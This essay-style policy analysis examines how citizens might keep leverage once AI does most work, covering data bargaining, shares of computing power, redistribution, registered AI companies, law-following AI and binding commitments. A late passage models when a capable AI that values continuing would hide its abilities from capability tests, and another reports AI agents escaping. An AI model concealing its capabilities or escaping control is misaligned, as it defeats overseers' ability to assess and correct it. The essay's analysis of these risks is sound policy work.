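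AI would weaken defection most directly. On the night of 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, an East German officer at a Berlin border crossing, faced a growing crowd, couldn't get clear orders from his superiors, and opened the barrier. An automatic gate would probably have stayed shut. A government with AI police would still need some engineers, and one engineer who leaked or altered the police system could do more damage than many defecting border guards. But watching and rewarding 50 engineers is much easier than doing the same for 50,000 police officers.

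Outside shocks would still happen, but they might not help ordinary people as they sometimes have. The Black Death killed perhaps half of England's population in 1348 and 1349. Labourers became scarce and could demand higher pay, and a 1351 law meant to hold wages down failed in the long run. If AI did most of the work, a plague wouldn't make the survivors more valuable to employers.

MacAskill expects advanced AI to predict and manage most natural disasters, so rulers would have fewer shocks to survive. Before then, AI may cause new shocks. Garbarino and Moolenaar cite reports that an attacker used an AI hacking tool to break into several large South Korean financial institutions within days in the autumn of 2026. If thousands of companies relied on the same model, one fault could stop them all at once. Such a failure might discredit AI management, but companies could return to human managers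 only if enough people still knew how to do the job.

New technology is more likely to undo economic lock-in than enforced lock-in. Nokia made about half of the smartphones sold worldwide in 2007, but by 2014 it had sold its phone business to Microsoft. If AI speeds up research, today's leading companies could lose their position even faster. MacAskill expects technological upheaval to end only when society has discovered almost everything it can, so leaders who wanted permanent power would first have to survive an exceptionally turbulent period. They would also have a better excuse for tightening control, since widespread surveillance might stop someone from using a new invention to kill millions.

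Rivalry depends least on human staff, since a company or country can challenge another even if AI does the work on both sides. It would end if one rival got far enough ahead. MacAskill thinks that if AI rapidly improved itself, a small lead could become decisive, and a single country or alliance would probably come to dominate. Rivals might also survive but be unable to threaten one another, if new weapons made territory much easier to defend than to attack.

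Even if rivalry continued, it might change who was in charge without giving most people any more say. In Critch's production web, when one automated company fails, another takes its place. A ruler with AI workers and an AI army would have less to gain from offering people rights than European elites did when they feared revolution or needed soldiers. Such a ruler might gain more by competing with other rulers for chips and electricity.

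## What would keep opposition possible?

People could keep some leverage after AI takes over most work if they controlled part of the computing power it runs on, and if the AI systems that replaced officials and police refused illegal orders. Companies and governments would probably have to agree to both while they still need people, because they would have little reason to later. Collective bargaining over data is easier to start now, but it would probably weaken as automation spreads.

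| Proposal | Who would have to agree | If AI did nearly all the work |
|---|---|---|
| Collective bargaining over data | People who produce information, and competition authorities | Weak, unless AI still needed new information from people |
| Shares of computing power | Legislatures, chip makers and data centre owners | Strong while computing power is scarce |
| Universal basic capital | Legislatures, preferably in many countries | Protects incomes, but gives people a say only if the shares carry votes |
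| Registered companies for AI agents | Legislatures, banks and other businesses | Useful while courts can enforce their judgments |
| Human officers | Legislatures | Gives people someone to sue, but little control |
| AI that refuses illegal orders | Developers and the governments that buy from them | Strong, if nobody can secretly retrain it |
| AI agents that work for citizens | Mostly the citizens themselves | Helps people who still have votes or something to withhold |
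| Limits on AI in campaigns | Legislatures, and in the United States the courts | Useful as long as candidates need votes |

### Bargaining over data

AI companies train their models on information that other people produced. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users should bargain together over that information. Information is expensive to produce but almost free to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Most of the value then goes to whoever can collect and process the most information.

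Under the proposal, producers would hand their rights to an organisation they trust, much like a guild. It would negotiate payment, limits on how AI companies use the material, and reports on what they did with it. If a company rejected the terms, the organisation would deny it access, and members would also have to stop it from scraping the same material elsewhere. Competition authorities may treat an agreement among rival sellers as price-fixing, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to say clearly which joint ventures are legal.

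Some people would rather rely on regulation or on models that anyone can download. Vincent and colleagues reply that AI companies have the political influence to weaken regulation, and they doubt that downloadable models alone would spread power widely enough.

A bigger problem is that AI companies may not need people's data for long. A boycott can't remove what a model has already learned, and reinforcement learning relies less on data from people. People would still know some things that AI didn't, such as what happened at last night's council meeting, but AI with enough cameras and sensors could learn many of those too. Bargaining over data could win people money and better terms over the next few years, but it would do much less for them in an economy where AI does the research and reporting.

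### Giving citizens computing power

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, proposes that states give each person a digital key to a portion of computing power. Only that person could activate this computing power or lease it to others. People could therefore refuse to lease it, much as workers can refuse to work, whereas a government that hands out money can later stop doing so.

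A simple calculation shows how large the shares would need to be. Suppose citizens hold keys to a fraction c of all computing power, a fraction f of them (with equal shares) go on strike, and output falls in proportion to the computing power that stops:

output lost = c × f

In the earlier example from Mohseni's bargaining model, people facing a fully independent AI economy needed to be able to cut its output by more than a fifth. If citizens held half of all computing power, more than 40% of them would have to join the strike. If they held a tenth, even a unanimous strike would not be enough. The real loss of output would probably be smaller than the formula suggests, because companies would move their most valuable work to the chips still running.

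Keyholders would also need a union, because someone with no wages and rent due will lease to almost anyone, and companies could get keyholders to undercut each other. Chips go out of date within years, so the right would have to cover each new generation of them. The keys would also protect people only if nobody could override them. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic authorisation. It proposes them as a way to prevent smuggling and does not present them as perfectly secure. A government that ran such a system for citizens' keys might be able to end a keyholders' strike by authorising the chips itself.

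Computing power might also become too plentiful to be worth withholding. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) finds that owning it affects what people can afford in the long run only if it keeps earning rents, or income from scarcity. In one version of the paper's model, those rents fall from about 64 units to almost nothing. In another, where limited computing capacity holds back production, they rise from about 446 to 607. Shares of computing power would therefore give people good leverage only in an economy where more computing power would always be useful.

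### Which redistribution would last?

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect hardware to stay scarce. In their model, production needs both physical capital, including chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. They compare what would happen to inequality in three scenarios:

- If AI remains a tool, inequality rises at first but then falls back towards its earlier level, because people's thinking is still scarce.
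- If AI can do only some essential tasks alone, the same thing happens, but the rise may last longer.
- If AI can do every essential task, it can run on whatever hardware is available, so hardware becomes the bottleneck. The share of income that goes to owners of physical capital approaches 100%, and the shares of both workers and AI software approach zero.

The policies have similar long-run effects in all three scenarios, but they matter most in the last one, where inequality doesn't fall back by itself:

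| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Falls | Falls |
| Tax on capital or computing power, paid out as a basic income | No change | Falls |
| Permits to build chips and robots, with the revenue paid out | No change | Falls |
| Tax on energy, land or consumption, paid out | No change | Falls somewhat |
| Tax on AI use (a "token tax"), paid out | No change | No lasting change |

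A token tax might work well at first, because very few people own AI software. But if software's share of national income eventually fell to 1%, even a 50% tax on it would raise only 0.5% of national income.

Universal basic capital gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital, for example through a public fund that owns shares in large companies. People couldn't sell their portion or acquire other people's, since ownership would then concentrate again.

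Suppose a few people own all capital, and capital income averages $100,000 a year per person. A 30% tax on that income, paid out equally, would give someone who owns nothing $30,000 a year. A public fund that owned 30% of all capital and paid out its income equally would give them the same amount. But under the tax, the few owners would keep all the capital, and Growiec and colleagues expect them to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than profits. Payments from the fund would grow with profits automatically, and taking them away would mean taking people's property.

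The study measures inequality, though, and contains little about power. If the fund held shares without votes, like the ones Anthropic's business partners own, citizens would get the money but have no say in how the companies are run. If the shares carried votes, whoever appointed the fund's managers could become extremely powerful.

Owners could also move their capital abroad, so these policies would work better if many countries adopted them together. One proposal in the study would base each company's contribution on its sales in the country, which are harder to move than a head office. Permits are harder to avoid than taxes because companies must buy them before they build anything.

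Countries without leading AI companies face the further problem of foreign ownership. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a Britain that brings data centres onshore and taxes both robots and digital services. Together these measures raise revenue equal to about 5.2% of output, but foreign owners still end up with around half of the capital stock. Britain could fund many public services this way and still have little control over the companies paying the taxes.

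### Giving AI agents a legal address

People can't sue a company if they can't find out which one harmed them. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an AI agent speed up their home internet. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' systems. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved the plan.

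One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI runs. It could hold property, sign contracts and appear in court. A public registry would record its human owners and a digital key that proves an agent is acting for it. Before making a deal, a business could check the key in a fraction of a second and see any limits on the agent's authority, such as a maximum of $10,000.

Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI agents to act through A-corps when they deal with the public, and require businesses to check that they do. Voluntary registration would miss many of the worst cases. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, and a money launderer would rather not know who they are dealing with.

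A-corps are also meant to deter the AI systems themselves. Almost any goal takes money and computing power to pursue, so even an AI manager that did not care about the law would have reason to avoid paying damages and to share control only with systems that had similar goals. A-corps that chose those systems badly would waste their assets and go out of business.

Critics could object that A-corps would speed up disempowerment by giving AI a convenient way to accumulate wealth. Under the proposal, owners could even let a successful AI manager spend some of the assets on its own goals, as a kind of salary. Arbel and colleagues answer that without A-corps, the gains from automation may well go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments can tax an A-corp's assets and share out the money. Voters could also ban A-corps from critical industries, or let them grow only if they had a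 good safety record.

This is a good answer to anyone who would otherwise leave AI agents unregistered. It is less convincing as a protection against concentrated power, because it assumes that voters and tax officials could still overrule very rich companies. Legislators could reduce this problem by writing the size limits into the original law, before any A-corp is rich enough to fight them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes that every AI agent have an identifier that leads to a legal entity with human oversight, but it recommends postponing any decision on AI rights. An AI agent can be copied in seconds while a child takes decades to grow up, so AI systems with property and votes could soon outnumber people. Human ownership of A-corps partly addresses this concern, but the basic idea doesn't limit how many one person could own.

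### Human officers

Many countries already require at least some human directors, but a director can approve everything without reading it. A stricter law could make a named person answer for particular decisions, such as mass dismissals or cutting off a town's electricity. American law has done something similar for company accounts since 2002. The chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must certify them, and can face up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false report.

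Companies might respond by hiring figureheads. In the 1990s, residents of Sark, a Channel Island with about 600 people, held thousands of directorships, mostly in companies they otherwise had nothing to do with. A law could limit how many posts one person holds and require companies to show that the officer had the time and authority to stop a decision.

Once AI did nearly all the work, even a conscientious officer could follow only a small part of it. But a court could still question the officer, who could still go to a newspaper.

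### AI that refuses illegal orders

The Kapp coup of 1920 failed partly because officials refused to cooperate. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws, which could preserve some of this protection after AI replaces the officials. These agents would serve their users only within the law, unlike "AI henchmen", the paper's term for agents that follow orders whether or not they are legal. The law could place duties on AI agents directly without giving them the rights of a person.

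*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that officials should verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before trusting them with state power. A president who planned to break the law would oppose this requirement. Legislators might still support it, because each party has to consider what the other would do with agents that would follow illegal orders after winning the next election.

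Nobody can simply write the law into a modern AI system. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) points out that such systems learn their behaviour through training, and that this behaviour doesn't reduce to fixed rules. The law may also fit AI systems poorly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that actions which are harmless when a person takes them could do serious damage at AI's speed and scale, and that many laws depend on what someone intended. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests focusing on the act a law forbids and setting intention aside. This would work for hacking, but it is harder for fraud, where an honest mistake and a crime can look the same.

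Law-following AI also protects people only as well as the law does. It would refuse to help a president cancel an election illegally, but it would enforce a properly passed law that banned strikes or halved everyone's benefits. It might change nothing in Hadshar's imagined America, where elections continue and the oligarchs may not need to break any law. Its great advantage is that it doesn't depend on anyone needing people's work. It would therefore still help in a fully automated state, as long as outsiders could check that nobody had retrained the systems.

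### AI agents that work for citizens

An AI agent that worked only for its user could read a 300-page bill, contest an unfair fine or warn the user about manipulative messages. It could also find 50,000 other people with the same complaint and arrange for them all to cancel a subscription on the same day. People often fail to act together because organising takes too much time, and agents could do much of that work.

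People can start using AI in this way without a new law. But most would rent their agent from a large AI company, possibly the one they wanted to oppose. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that AI agents owe their users duties like those of a lawyer or trustee, including loyalty and a duty to keep them informed. These duties would help if somebody could check that the agents fulfilled them. Social media platforms and banks would also have to give the agents access, which they might not do voluntarily.

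People could also delegate too much to their AI agents. If the agents negotiated a policy among themselves, the losing side might not know why it lost or how to challenge the result. It is safer to let agents inform and organise people but leave the voting to people.

Agents make people's existing leverage easier to use but create very little new leverage. In a fully automated economy, a citizen's agent could still organise a strike perfectly, but the strike would not affect employers, because they would no longer need the strikers' labour.

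### Limits on AI in campaigns

Most existing campaign rules on AI are about labeling AI content, which may not reduce AI's influence much. Limiting how much and how fast campaign chatbots write could do more, since Hackenburg and colleagues' AI outperformed coached debaters because it wrote more and faster. Campaigns could publish their chatbots' conversations, with voters' names removed, so that opponents and journalists could answer false claims. Rules could also require a person to approve the campaign's main messages and budget.

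American courts would probably reject some of these limits as restrictions on free speech. In 1976 the Supreme Court struck down caps on campaign spending, but it allowed the government to offer public money to candidates who accepted a cap. Congress could make the same offer to candidates who limited their use of AI.

Barack Obama turned down public money for the 2008 general election because he could raise far more privately, and no major-party presidential nominee has taken it since that year. Candidates offered public money to limit their use of AI would likewise keep to the limit only while the money was worth more to them than the votes AI could win.

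These limits would still be useful after most jobs had gone, because candidates would still need votes. But they would not help voters whose candidates all had the same policies.

### Acting while people still have leverage

Mohseni recommends securing commitments while people can still halt the move to more independent AI, because they would get worse terms later. But even an early agreement would have to bind a party that may one day be able to outthink whoever enforces it. This is a reason to prefer arrangements that transfer something now, such as voting shares or keys to computing power, over promises to do so later.

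Governments tend to regulate AI late. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites a mapping project which found that AI rules focus on systems already in use, by which point earlier design choices are hard to undo.

Mohseni also wants governments to track how much AI depends on people, as well as how capable it is. The key measure is how much of the labour, chips and electricity that AI needs still requires human work. Regulators could adapt bank stress tests by asking large companies how long they could operate if all their technicians or drivers stopped working. If the answer rose from three days to three months, those workers would have lost a lot of leverage, even if their wages hadn't changed.

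Measuring capability alone has another weakness. If people will halt any AI that passes a certain threshold, a capable AI that values continuing has a reason to hide its ability, whether or not its goals are harmful. In the model, hiding is worthwhile when

cost of hiding < (1 − η) × V

where η is the chance that a test exposes the deception and V is what the AI gains by continuing. If V is 100 and hiding costs 10, a test that catches 80% of cases isn't good enough, because hiding is still worth 20. A test that catches 95% is. Companies have a similar reason to understate what their models can do if strict rules apply only above a threshold. They could misreport their dependence on people too, but payrolls and chip orders leave records that outsiders can check.

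Mohseni also advises people to preserve their ability to make AI worse off if talks fail. Following this advice carelessly would be risky, because a switch that lets the public shut down data centres would also be a target for terrorists and hostile governments.

Finally, Mohseni asks who benefits from control of computing. Safety researchers often propose that governments monitor or restrict advanced chips, which could help contain a dangerous AI. But this would give power to the officials or companies in charge of the chips. Everyone else would benefit from that power only if they could still vote those officials out or take them to court.

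### A promise and a binding commitment

AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

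Outside auditors could help by noticing problems sooner than OpenAI did in July, when it took days to discover that its agents had escaped. But the companies will choose their auditors before the minimum standards exist, and missing a voluntary deadline doesn't by itself break a law.

A commitment binds a company when breaking it costs more than keeping it:

q × F > G

Here q is the chance that the company gets caught, F is the penalty and G is what it gains by breaking its word. If skipping an audit saves the company $1 billion and the chance of getting caught is 50%, the penalty must be more than $2 billion to deter it. Under a voluntary accord, the penalty is mostly bad publicity and the president's anger, and the president may have other reasons to stay on good terms with the company.

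Voluntary promises can become binding. After the Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, the company accepted a formal order in 2012. In 2019 it had to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, because the commission found that it had violated the order. The same fine would be 0.05% of revenue for an AI company that took in $10 trillion a year, as in Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045. A penalty meant to deter companies even as they grow should therefore be a share of revenue, as in the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for the most serious violations.

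Congress could turn the December deadline into law, let a regulator choose the auditors and require companies to publish the audit results. States and towns could act without Congress, because AI companies still need their land, electricity and permits. Local governments could refuse to approve a new data centre unless the company signed a contract that required independent audits and that a court could enforce.
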